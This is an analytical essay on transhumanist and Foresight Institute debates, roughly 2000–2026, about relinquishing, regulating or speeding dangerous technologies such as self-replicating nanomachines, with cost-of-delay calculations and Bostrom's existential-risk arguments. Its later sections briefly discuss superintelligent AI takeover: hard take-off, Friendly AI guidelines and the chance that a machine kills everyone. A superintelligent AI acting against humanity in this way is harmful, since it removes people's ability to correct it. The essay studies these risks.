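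The drafters could not agree on treaties. They wrote that there were reasonable arguments on both sides, and as a group they endorsed no specific proposal. They feared that under a treaty only the United States and other rule-following countries would fall behind. But they suggested that moral repugnance had perhaps held back biological weapons, even though these were fairly easy to make. This was Joy's favourite precedent, and it counts against the idea that a ban must be completely effective to do any good.

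### What changed in 2004 and 2006?

In 2004, Jacobstein turned the rules into scorecards for version 4 of the Guidelines. Professionals, companies and governments would rate their compliance with each rule from 0 to 5. This made the Guidelines more specific, but they still relied on self-assessment.

The more important change was to the advice on replicators. In 2000 the drafters had mostly explained how to make them safe. In 2004 the Foresight Institute advised manufacturers not to use them at all, following a paper in which Phoenix and Drexler argued that they were unnecessary. A factory could instead use tiny tools fixed in place, which would pass parts along and join them into larger ones, like robots on an assembly line. A tool taken out of the factory would be inert, so this design protects against accidents better than making replicators depend on a vitamin or giving them a termination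 date.

Restricting replicators did not help with deliberate misuse, and it made defence harder to plan. According to Lewis, Kurzweil argued that any immune system against hostile replicators would itself need replicators. In version 6 of the Foresight guidelines, from April 2006, Jacobstein allowed them provided they could not act autonomously. He also conceded that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls, so the world might need active monitoring and an immune system as well.

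Joy had rejected this shield in his essay. Jacobstein admitted that an enemy might reprogram it to attack itself, as in autoimmune disease, but replied that natural immune systems are useful despite being imperfect. The analogy has the same weakness as Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses, because a shield for the whole planet might have to work the first time.

Jacobstein was more open to legal controls than the drafters had been in 2000. The 2004 version had already allowed that treaties might cover particular weapons made with nanotechnology, though not the technology itself. In 2006 he added that controls on nuclear weapons had been partly effective, but with materials that were hard to get, and that better sensors might make future treaties easier to verify. The group still endorsed no treaty. The claim about an imperfect ban had also become more cautious. The 2000 version said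 that a 99.99 per cent effective ban "would" result in development by those who evaded it. From 2004 the word was "could", which is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that evaders succeed.

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, went much further and proposed a treaty that would give one international body exclusive rights to self-replicating technology. Member states would prosecute anyone else who tried to develop it, and the body would sell access to responsible customers at a profit. This would concentrate the worst risks in a few visible places, but it would also give the body overseeing those risks a financial interest in taking them.

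The Guidelines had only a modest effect on policy. In 2003, advisers used them to word part of a US House bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, covering self-replicating machines, encryption and defensive technologies. Freitas and Merkle regret that the final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. Jacobstein later wrote that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made it hard to get organisations to accept the Guidelines.

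### How close was this to More's position?

More and the Foresight group shared most of their premises. Both expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive, thought the poor and the sick had most to lose from delay, and believed that a general ban would leave careful people defenseless. But More wanted any fine-grained relinquishment to be voluntary. The Foresight group preferred self-regulation and the minimum necessary law, yet version 3.7 of the Guidelines already called for legal liability for accidents and criminal prosecution for some misuse. The group hoped the Guidelines would eventually become the basis of a legally enforceable framework, possibly with laboratory certificates, random inspections and stiff penalties. Apart from the ban, this was close to the inspections Joy had proposed.

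The Foresight guidelines also addressed a question More had left open: how open societies could stay ahead if they published everything they learned. People could freely buy the products of molecular manufacturing unless a product threatened global security, but only "responsible actors" who had accepted the rules could have the means to develop them, and developers would guard their designs. Somebody would have to decide who was responsible, and Jacobstein acknowledged in 2006 that the world had no agreed definition. Extropians had reason to worry about who would decide, because they distrusted central control.

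Joy also moved a little closer to Foresight's position. In late 2000, according to a *Wired* report that Foresight passed on, he said he was calling for common sense and that people had misread him as wanting a ban on some types of research. This is hard to reconcile with his essay. But he kept talking to Foresight, and Jacobstein drew on comments from both Joy and a "Max Moore", presumably Max More, when preparing version 5 of the guidelines in 2005.

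## How many lives does delay cost, and does that settle the matter?

More and the Foresight group thought that the sick and the poor had the most to lose from a ban on nanotechnology, but neither estimated how many lives a ban would cost. Others in the same circle were more willing to give numbers. Robert Bradbury, who had spoken about ageing at two earlier Extropy Institute conferences, said at the June 2001 conference that opponents of the new technologies had "the blood of billions" on their hands, and asked what would follow if they were wrong. *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* (Angelica, 2001) reported that the audience applauded.

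The United Nations estimates that about 52 million people died in 2000, out of a world population of about 6.1 billion. At that rate, two billion deaths would take about 38 years. Bradbury's remark could therefore be true only if opponents delayed for decades a technology that would prevent nearly all deaths.

### Where the argument came from

Economists had been making a similar complaint about drug regulators since the 1970s. Peltzman (1973) argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that an American law of 1962 had cost patients more in lost new drugs than it had saved them on useless ones. Milton Friedman publicised the findings in *Newsweek*. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) told libertarian readers that the law cost 300 to 400 million dollars a year in sickness and death that drugs could have prevented. Max More cited a later version of the complaint from Sam Kazman, a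 lawyer at a free-market think tank in Washington, who asked how many people had died during the review of a drug that would start saving lives the day it was approved.

The extropians and their allies applied the question to ageing. Robert Freitas told a conference of the cryonics company Alcor in November 2002 that nearly 55 million people had died in 2001, about 52 million of them from "natural" causes, by which he meant anything except accidents, suicide and war. In the published lecture, *Death is an Outrage* (2003), Freitas valued the yearly loss at 100 trillion dollars and reckoned that if each life would fill one book, natural death destroyed three Libraries of Congress a year. Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist, put deaths from ageing at about 100,000 a day. His rate is lower than Freitas's partly because Freitas's total includes children who died of malaria or measles, who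 needed bed nets and existing vaccines more than nanotechnology.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into a story, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), in which a dragon eats thousands of people every day and wise men teach that this is natural and even good. Engineers finally kill it with a missile, and the king laments that they could have done so years earlier. Bostrom's moral was that people have resigned themselves to ageing in the same way and have compelling reasons to fight it. During testing, a stray missile hits a hospital and kills hundreds, but the engineers carry on. Most readers will probably agree with them, because the dragon kills far more people every day. Joy, however, was worried about a test that might kill everybody, and the fable doesn't include that risk.

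### What does the argument assume?

*The Fable Of The Dragon-Tyrant*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, said that each year of delay brings "another fifty million deaths that might have been prevented".

1. The technology would save lives.
2. Restricting it would delay it.
3. A death from delay matters as much as a death from using the technology.
4. So restriction kills.

The conclusion states the harm a restriction does, but not whether the restriction is worthwhile. A speed limit delays ambulances, so one could just as fairly say that it kills people, but it may still save more people than it kills.

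### How likely was the cure?

Freitas expected the first medical nanorobots within ten or twenty years, but doctors still had none by late 2026. The machines would enter every cell once a year, clear out accumulated waste, replace damaged chromosomes and repair broken structures. He admitted that nobody had complete designs for many of them, even in theory.

Freitas also argued that American life expectancy at birth was rising by 2.3 years per decade, and that if it rose by ten, medicine would be keeping pace with ageing. Since the rate had jumped fivefold in the 1890s, he thought it could plausibly quadruple in ten or twenty years. But the early gains came from sanitation, vaccination and other measures that mostly saved the young. On Freitas's own figures, the age a 70-year-old American could expect to reach rose only from 80 in 1850 to 83 a century and a half later, which is poor evidence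 that medicine was about to defeat old age.

No government adopted relinquishment, and ageing still kills people. A ban on molecular nanotechnology in 2000 would therefore have caused few extra deaths over the next quarter of a century, because the research it stopped would not have produced a cure by then. A missed forecast does not prove that a cure is impossible, though, and Freitas might reply that governments barely tried to develop one.

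Several of the main covid-19 vaccines depended on genetic engineering, and a broad ban on it would have prevented them. The argument that a ban would prevent cures is therefore much stronger against banning a whole productive field than against banning one speculative branch of it.

### How much does restriction really delay?

At the 2001 conference Kurzweil argued that nobody could stop the dangerous technologies and keep the good ones, because "they are the same ones". Reason's *Live from Extro-5* (2001) gives his example of methods that could cure cancers but also produce pathogens for biological warfare. If so, any restriction on the dangerous technology also delays the cure. The argument is fairly convincing for genetic engineering but less so for nanotechnology, since Foresight decided in 2004 that factories would not need self-replicating machines.

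Peltzman's study remains the classic evidence that regulation can slow medicine down. Before 1962, American law required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe. Amendments that year also made them prove that it worked, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over clinical trials and removed the 180-day limit on its decisions. The number of new chemical entities, drugs with a formula nobody had marketed before, fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

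To find out how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman built a model of drug innovation from data for 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already on the market. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. As a check, he compared the United States with Britain and found that it had introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71. He estimated that the net harm to consumers was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

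Peltzman's model rests on fifteen yearly observations. Drug introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so his result depends on his forecast that they would have recovered without the law. The study measures what drugs were worth to the people who bought them. It does not count deaths, and Peltzman left the law's effects on safety to a longer work.

Later writers have been bolder. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, blame the amendments for "six decades of lost lives". Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies, had helped get the amendments through Congress, but Peltzman noted that the FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the old rules. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. He also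 pointed out that people waiting for an approved treatment turn to unproven ones outside the FDA's control, a drawback that earlier studies had missed.

The vaccines are a nearly ideal case for the argument because they existed, trials already under way would soon show whether they worked, and the disease was killing thousands of people a day. None of this was true of nanorobots in 2000.

Golden Rice, the vitamin A rice that Joy had cautiously approved of, is a harder case. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced it in January 2000 and hoped it would prevent blindness and early death among children who ate little but rice. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, the agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) tried to measure the harm to India from going without it. They treated approval as an irreversible step that a government might reasonably put off while it waited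 for more information. They calculated that waiting made sense only if the government believed approval would cost at least 199 million dollars a year, and they took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power. They estimated that a decade's delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years.

Their calculation assumes that India could have had the rice from the start of the decade. *Disembedding grain* (Stone and Glover 2016) disputed this, arguing that the rice was not ready and that breeders were still struggling to get good yields from it. The rice of 2000 also contained little beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and a much richer version appeared only in 2005. Potrykus answered such criticism by blaming regulation for slowing down the breeding as well. He may be partly right, but the project would have taken many years in any case, and the figure of 1.4 million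 life years does not separate those years from the ones that regulation added. Any estimate that counts the delay from the first announcement will blame regulators for ordinary technical failures.

### Are deaths from delay as bad?

Many people think killing someone is worse than letting them die, and on that view the deaths from a dangerous technology weigh more than the deaths from its absence. This supports Joy's case less than it might seem. A government that declines to fund research lets people die, but one that forbids a willing company to sell a working cure to a willing patient is more like someone who holds back a rescuer, which most people would consider much closer to killing.

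Daniel Callahan, co-founder of the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, made the best-known objection about research funding. In *What Price Better Health?* (2003) he accepted that medical research is a great good but denied that society has a duty to put it above other values. He argued that because people will always die of something, a duty to conquer every cause of death would never end and could justify almost any expense or experiment. In his view, a society that spends money on schools instead of research into ageing has not wronged the people who later die of old age.

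Callahan's objection works against Freitas, who wanted more resources for longevity research, and against More's complaint that nobody marches for it. It works less well against opponents of bans, because a person can deny any duty to look for a cure and still think it wrong to stop others from looking. Bradbury's phrase about blood on people's hands fits blocking research much better than declining to pursue it.

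Drugs also differ from Joy's technologies in who bears the risk. A patient who takes a new medicine mostly risks his own health and can refuse it, but nobody could refuse an engineered plague. Arguments for quicker drug approval rely heavily on the patient's consent, which is missing in the case of a plague, even though this does not make a death from plague worse than a death from cancer. A supporter of restriction can therefore agree with Peltzman about the FDA and with Joy about replicators.

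### How much risk is a year worth?

The most favourable case for the extropians is a technology certain to end all death. Delaying it by a year would mean 52 million deaths in a population of 6.1 billion, or 0.85 per cent of everyone alive. A 0.85 per cent chance of extinction would mean the same number of deaths on average. So if the two kinds of death count equally, and only existing people count, a year's delay is worth imposing when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.85 percentage points.

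Now let s be the chance that the technology works and D the number of years by which restriction really delays it. The break-even reduction in risk, in percentage points, is

0.85 × s × D.

| Chance that it works | One year's delay | Five years' delay | Twenty years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 | 4.3 | 17 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

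Joy had cited Leslie's figure of 30 per cent for the risk of extinction. On that figure, and assuming the technology had a one in ten chance of ending death, a five-year moratorium would be justified if it removed even a fiftieth of the risk. The extropians would have to reply, as More and Merkle did, that a moratorium would remove none of the risk or would add to it, and the figure of fifty million deaths a year is not evidence for either claim.

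The table counts lives, which overstates the case for speed when the technology is an ordinary cure. Someone saved from heart disease at 75 may gain ten years, whereas extinction would take about forty from the average person. If the cure gave each person ten more years, counting years instead of lives would reduce every figure in the table to a quarter.

But Joy proposed no time limit, which changes the result in the extropians' favour. If nobody ever develops the technology, everyone now alive will die. Giving up a one in ten chance of preventing all those deaths loses as many lives, on average, as a ten-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. The forgone-cures argument is therefore fairly weak against a pause but strong against permanent relinquishment, provided that the cure had a decent chance of arriving in time and no safer research would have led to it.

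### Counting people who do not exist yet

All of this ignores future generations. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) includes them, and at first it appears to make an extreme case for haste. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. If technology let ten billion people live around each one, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or about a hundred trillion for every second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Both losses are vastly larger than 52 million deaths a year.

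Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of what humanity could achieve in that time, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckoned that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

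If only existing people count, the same single point justifies a delay of about fourteen months, even for a technology certain to end death. So the disagreement about whose lives matter makes far more difference than any disagreement about nanorobots. (Later writers have often missed that the paper was about delay. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that they tend to use the phrase for the loss from extinction.)

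On person-affecting views, only people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we do, count morally. These views have some appeal, since someone who is never born doesn't miss anything. But they restore only part of the case for speed, because extinction would kill existing people too. Anyone who gives future people even a small fraction of the weight of present ones, and adds everything up, will end up close to Bostrom's first conclusion, because there could be so many future people.

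### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out the person-affecting case for artificial intelligence far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Without it, he assumes, people have forty more years on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the machine kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

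(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

That is a choice between now and never, which is the comparison most favourable to speed, as it was in the argument against Joy. It also relies on averages in a way many people would reject. By this measure, a machine certain to kill 97 people in every hundred would be no worse than one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody.

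Bostrom then lets the developer wait while safety research lowers the risk. In the simplest version, waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit of another year's reduction in the risk of catastrophe outweighs the loss from that year's ordinary deaths. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives a wait of about nine years. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about four years, because the risk soon becomes small. If research removes only a hundredth each year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting lowers the risk so little.

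Over short periods, the formula favours launching too early. To get an average of forty remaining years, Bostrom gives everybody a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. The real rate is lower because most people are not old, and it will rise only as they age. In the example where research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. With the real death rate, it would be better to wait until the risk was about 6 per cent.

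Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for people who care less about the distant future, or who would not risk their present life for a much longer one. Both usually lengthen the wait, while assuming a better life after the launch shortens it. He also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he suggests reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. More's extropian position in 2000 included no such pause. Bostrom is closer to that position when he lists ways a pause might go wrong, which include research moving underground, a totalitarian apparatus of control and a temporary halt that hardens into "permanent relinquishment".

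Callahan argued in *Setting Limits* (1987) that medicine should not try to extend life beyond a natural span. Bostrom also considers the similar idea that a life is like a cup that is full at about seventy, and concedes that it would justify much longer delays. He replies that old age now seems unattractive because of illness and loneliness, which the technology might remove. Even so, in a study he cites of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

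Binder (2021) had found similar results in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher one. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and called that position abhorrent. Häggström was 58 and doubted that he would reach 65, given the danger from AI. He is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom's model is supposed to serve, but he puts the danger and the value of waiting higher than Bostrom does.

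On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems and that people would cite it to argue for acceleration anyway. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be one faction in a "moral parliament", where each ethical view has a limited number of votes and the sheer number of future people cannot outvote everyone else. In his note introducing the online version, Bostrom wrote that he had originally planned to analyse the timing with future generations included, but had put that off and might never do it.

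## Which transhumanists rejected the libertarian answer?

Bostrom put safety before speed in *Astronomical Waste*, and other transhumanists also found More's answer to Joy incomplete. Very few people in the movement wanted relinquishment, but its members disagreed about who should control a dangerous technology and what to do if its first accident might kill everyone. More, Burch and the journalist Ronald Bailey relied on open societies and private rules. James Hughes, and later the futurist Jamais Cascio, wanted public control. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried most about disasters that would leave nobody to learn from them.

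### Private rules and open societies

The extropians distrusted government long before they disagreed with Joy. In 1991 *Extropy* ran an essay by Tom Bell on "privately produced law" and one by More called "Order Without Orderers". For some years the Extropian Principles included "spontaneous order", the idea that free people coordinate better without central direction. In version 3.0 More replaced this with the milder "open society", and wrote that extropian ideas could fit several kinds of liberal state. Hughes noticed that More's reading list still leaned towards anarcho-capitalism, the view that markets could do the work of the state.

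At the June 2001 conference, Burch said that extropians did not want to force their plans on anyone, but individual autonomy was "fundamentally incompatible" with the limits their opponents wanted. Bailey, who covered the conference for Reason, warned the same audience about the precautionary principle. He said it would bar the sale of any new technology until regulators had approved it as safe and "socially necessary."

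None of them opposed all rules. Burch had helped to draft the Foresight Guidelines, which called for legal liability after accidents. In a later journal article, More counted pressure from socially responsible investment funds as a type of regulation. He left open whether regulatory agencies should be involved, but wrote that, "if involved", they should use the proactionary principle.

Liability and private codes have an advantage over licensing because nobody has to foresee every danger. A company that fears a lawsuit will look for hazards that no official has thought of. But courts, like insurers, can only respond to disasters small enough for the victims to survive and sue.

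Goertzel objected instead that the extropian creed, which he called "libertarian transhumanism", lacked compassion. When he once suggested to the email list that compassion was an ethical universal, some members attacked him and others answered in the style of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness. He let his membership lapse after the free month. Goertzel also quoted Moravec, who had told the critic Mark Dery in 1993 that the social effects of robots hardly mattered, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel thought the idea that unregulated technology would eventually enrich the poor was plausible but wrong, and he noticed that extropians wrote very little about how this would happen.

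Goertzel's evidence was thin in places. He suspected that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and he drew much of his portrait from a single friend. Max More had also written at length about the sick and the hungry. In the early 2002 poll of the list, 18 per cent of respondents called themselves liberal or left-wing, so the group was less uniform than Goertzel suggested. But he was right that a belief in free markets did not guarantee the poor a share of the benefits. Paulina Borsook, a writer for *Wired*, had made a similar attack in 1996, when she debated More online and accused him of selfishness and elitism.

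These criticisms concern who gets the benefits of technology. A society could give everyone free implants and still not know how to deal with dangerous self-replicating technology.

### Hughes and public regulation

Hughes shared Goertzel's dislike of the extropians' politics and proposed an alternative programme. In 2002 he argued that only regulation by accountable governments would reassure a frightened public. Unions resist automation less when their members can expect retraining and a safety net, and people are more willing to live near a power station if an agency checks it. He thought regulation would slow innovation at first but make it easier later. His argument is about winning public consent and doesn't show that a regulator could prevent a catastrophe.

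Hughes found some support in the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which Bostrom had organised in the late 1990s as a broader alternative to Extropy Institute. The WTA's Transhumanist Declaration said that both unnecessary prohibitions and extinction through advanced technology would be tragic. It called for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". An accompanying FAQ suggested that taxes could pay for wider access to enhancements, and expressed the hope that the rule of law would extend to relations between countries.

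Hughes read these documents as a break with the extropians, who in his view generally dismissed talk of catastrophe. That was unfair to Burch and to More, who had worried in print about runaway AI. More had also contributed to the WTA documents, and the Declaration endorsed no party and named no regulator. The programme of global regulation was largely Hughes's own. When he helped reorganise the WTA from late 2001, some extropians suspected him of using it to promote left-wing politics, though Extropy Institute affiliated with it.

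Hughes wrote a paper in 2001 on whether to answer apocalyptic technologies with relinquishment or regulation, and developed his argument more fully in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007). He agreed with Joy that the danger was real and that even a slight chance of it deserved a response. But he thought governments would never give up technologies with so many peaceful uses. He also thought a complete ban would stop research on vaccines and other defences, and would leave people more exposed to natural epidemics and asteroids.

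Hughes welcomed voluntary codes only as a way to gain time. He wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories, and governments willing to back them with sanctions and, if necessary, military force. He took from the biologist George Church the idea that every machine for making DNA should carry an electronic locator, block the production of dangerous germs and go only to approved laboratories. Freitas had suggested satellites that would detect the heat of runaway replicators. Hughes also proposed that officials review some scientific papers before publication, and that a tax on the companies that profited pay for research into defences.

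Much of this resembles Joy's inspections and faces the same objection, that governments unwilling to open their laboratories to enforce a ban may not open them to a regulator either. Hughes could answer that regulation, unlike a ban, lets countries keep the benefits. The International Atomic Energy Agency works on roughly this bargain, checking that countries with nuclear power stations are not using them to make bombs. A similar arrangement might well persuade a country that wants new medicines.

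It would be less persuasive to an army. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons already allowed peaceful research, but in 2001 the American government still rejected a draft protocol on inspections, citing commercial secrets and its own work on biodefence. (Hughes wrote that the United States withdrew from the treaty, but it remained a member.) The government wanted to protect its secrets, which regulation threatens as much as a ban does. Hughes conceded that inspected states can deceive any monitoring system, and that dangerous work now fits into very small laboratories. He admitted that his agencies might sound as "quixotic" as giving up the technologies altogether.

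Hughes had a better argument against the extropian view that regulation and freedom are opposed. He wrote that the worst threats come from secret military programmes and groups that hide in closed countries. In an open society, unions, campaigners and journalists can notice a suspicious laboratory and complain about it. Hughes valued open societies for this ability to supervise technology, whereas Max More had valued their ability to develop it faster than their enemies.

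### Cascio's reversibility principle

Cascio, who had co-founded the environmental website WorldChanging, objected to the assumption that nobody could steer technology. In *Open the Future*, Cascio (2004) criticised people who treated a technological singularity, a sudden break in history brought about by superhuman intelligence, as inevitable and resistance as ridiculous. Hughes had made much the same complaint, comparing the extropians' hopes with the Second Coming, which arrives without any collective effort. Respondents to the 2002 poll expected the next event that would reshape humanity's future in 2017, on average, which gave them little reason to spend ten years negotiating a treaty.

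In March 2006 Cascio offered the reversibility principle as an alternative to both the precautionary and the proactionary principle. *Cascio's Reversibility Principle*, a blog post from that month, quotes his text. The principle applies to useful technologies whose harms are uncertain but might be serious. Under it, decision-makers should adopt "a strong bias towards the ability to step back and reverse the decision". They must base their fears on science, allow for unintended uses, count the benefits lost by not going ahead, and consider how the technology will interact with what already exists. They should then revisit the decision as evidence comes in. In a passage excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Dangerous Knowledge* (2006), Cascio wrote that the aim was a world that "maximizes our flexibility in response to challenges".

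His example was genetically modified crops, which engineers should design so that farmers could remove them from the environment if an unexpected problem appeared. This is more useful than a general demand for safety because it gives engineers something to build. It also keeps mistakes small enough to correct, so people can learn from them.

Cascio himself was unsure whether people could reverse such decisions, or predict the outcomes well enough to know which ones they would want to reverse. A refusal may also be irreversible, at least for patients who die waiting for a cure. Cascio told decision-makers to count lost benefits, but his principle, which he called a heuristic, includes no rule for choosing when both options do permanent harm.

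More's *The Proactionary Principle* overlaps with Cascio's text here. It gives "irreversible or persistent impacts" priority over temporary ones, but only for choosing among ways to reduce a technology's side effects. Cascio applied the test to the decision whether to develop or release the technology at all.

*Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006) objects more bluntly that the principle will fail with weapons because no military has ever abandoned a type of weapon over its risks. That is too strong, since the United States did renounce biological weapons, which is Joy's favourite precedent. But an army that does not want to give up a weapon will not care whether it can, and Cascio did not say who would force it to.

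### No second attempt

Most of these proposals assume that people will notice a mistake in time. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, considered mistakes that people would notice too late. He defined an existential risk as one in which a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by suffering many of them. They cannot learn this way from a disaster that ends humanity, so they have to act before one happens.

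He counted the first atomic test as the first human-made existential risk, because some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They later showed that this was impossible. In a story Hughes tells, the physicist Arthur Compton would rather have lost the war than accept a risk of three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of that size meant some 7,000 deaths on average, fewer than the war caused on a typical day. If the story is accurate, Compton must have thought extinction far worse than the sum of the deaths in it. That judgement separates Bostrom's camp from people who only count the living.

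Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. This estimate was subjective, and he did not derive it from his list of dangers. Like Joy, he feared deliberate misuse more than accidents, and he ranked the misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction, above nuclear war. He ranked a gray goo accident sixth, because engineers could use safeguards like those Foresight recommended.

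Bostrom's verdict on relinquishment was partly practical and partly philosophical. He thought that nobody could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial value, and that someone would evade any ban on a technology that needs neither rare materials nor big factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since each factory that obeys it reduces the harm, but a single breach of a ban on replicators could be fatal. This improves on Merkle's claim that an imperfect ban achieves nothing, because Bostrom distinguishes the technologies for which that might be true.

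Bostrom defined existential disaster to include permanent stagnation. In his view, if people never developed the technology to become posthuman, humanity would lose most of its potential even if everyone lived comfortably. Permanent relinquishment would therefore be an existential disaster by definition. Joy could reject the definition, since he regarded a posthuman future as a threat. Bostrom agreed with More that survival alone was not enough, but still concluded that safety comes first.

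Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Suppose one policy would make the world very rich with a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster, and another would make it moderately rich with a 9 per cent chance. Under Maxipok, the second is better. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because extinction is possible whatever people do, it is always the worst case, and maximin would therefore imply that everyone should enjoy themselves while they can. Bostrom presented Maxipok as a guide to priorities rather than an absolute principle, because other things matter morally too.

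Yudkowsky applied the same worry to artificial intelligence. Goertzel described him in 2000 as a young libertarian extropian who wanted to write a modest program that could improve its own code until it surpassed people. Discussions on Yudkowsky's email list had led to the creation of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to pursue this goal. By the following summer, the Institute had published guidelines on how to make such a machine friendly.

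The extropians held a session called "Ensuring Friendly Super Intelligence" at their June 2001 conference. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, defined friendliness as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human harming actions", and the panel discussed software features that might produce it. The participants disagreed about how quickly superhuman intelligence would emerge. In a "hard take-off", one independent machine would improve itself beyond human intelligence very quickly. In a "soft take-off", superhuman intelligence would develop gradually out of many systems people were already using to enhance themselves.

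More's plan to merge with the machines depends on a soft take-off, in which people could correct each system before building the next. After a hard take-off, they might have no chance to correct anything. Bailey thought superhuman machines would probably arrive within forty years and wrote of the Institute's guidelines, "let's hope they've got it right". His attitude was strangely relaxed, given that people might get only one attempt at building such a machine. He proposed no agency to check the guidelines and would probably not have trusted one.

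### Which technology should come first?

Bostrom thought some people would evade bans, so he proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive, which he thought governments and funders could do more easily. Under this approach, which he called differential technological development, people should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biotechnology this means funding vaccines, sensors and protective clothing while delaying work on biological weapons. In nanotechnology it means having defences in place before many countries or groups can build replicators.

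More and Kurzweil had hoped that speeding up the whole field would produce better defences. Bostrom thought that discoveries were neutral for security if they helped attackers and defenders equally. He made an exception for discoveries by "responsible" countries, which could use them to stay ahead, although almost every country will regard itself as responsible.

The approach depends on being able to tell protective research from dangerous research in advance, which is often impossible. Bostrom cited Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

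He used the idea to argue that it would be better to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology. In his view, a friendly superintelligence could quickly design defences against replicators, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. People would also have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway.

Some invented figures illustrate the argument. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent from nanotechnology and 30 per cent from superintelligence. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both, and the total risk is 44 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and reduces the risk from nanotechnology to 2 per cent, the total is about 31 per cent. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If people used the extra time to make it safer, and its risk fell to 10 per cent, nanotechnology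 first would be the better order, with a total risk of 28 per cent. In his later work on timing, Bostrom assumes that safety research can lower the risk in this way, so his 2002 conclusion is less secure than he made it sound.

### A replicator that an army wants

Suppose a company has designed a replicator that feeds on plants and soil and can copy itself outdoors. An army wants it as a weapon, a rival country is about two years behind, and nobody has a defence. Bostrom discussed a similar case in his paper, but More and Hughes did not, so their answers have to be inferred from their writing on other matters.

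Burch could tell the company that the Foresight Guidelines forbid the machine, but the Guidelines are voluntary and the army is paying for it. The threat of lawsuits is also weak, because a government can protect its contractors. Max More had equated unilateral relinquishment with unilateral disarmament, which suggests he would let an open society keep the design and hurry to build a defence. That would leave the most dangerous machine in the world to the state, the institution extropians trusted least.

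Hughes would want a treaty that outlawed the weapon and permitted safer nanotechnology, with inspectors in both the company and the army. The treaty would deal with the right institution but would probably come too late. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s trying to agree on inspections for biological weapons and failed. Cascio would refuse to release a machine that nobody could recall, though he might accept one that needed an artificial ingredient to copy itself. The army might even prefer that version, since the original could also damage plants and soil in its own country.

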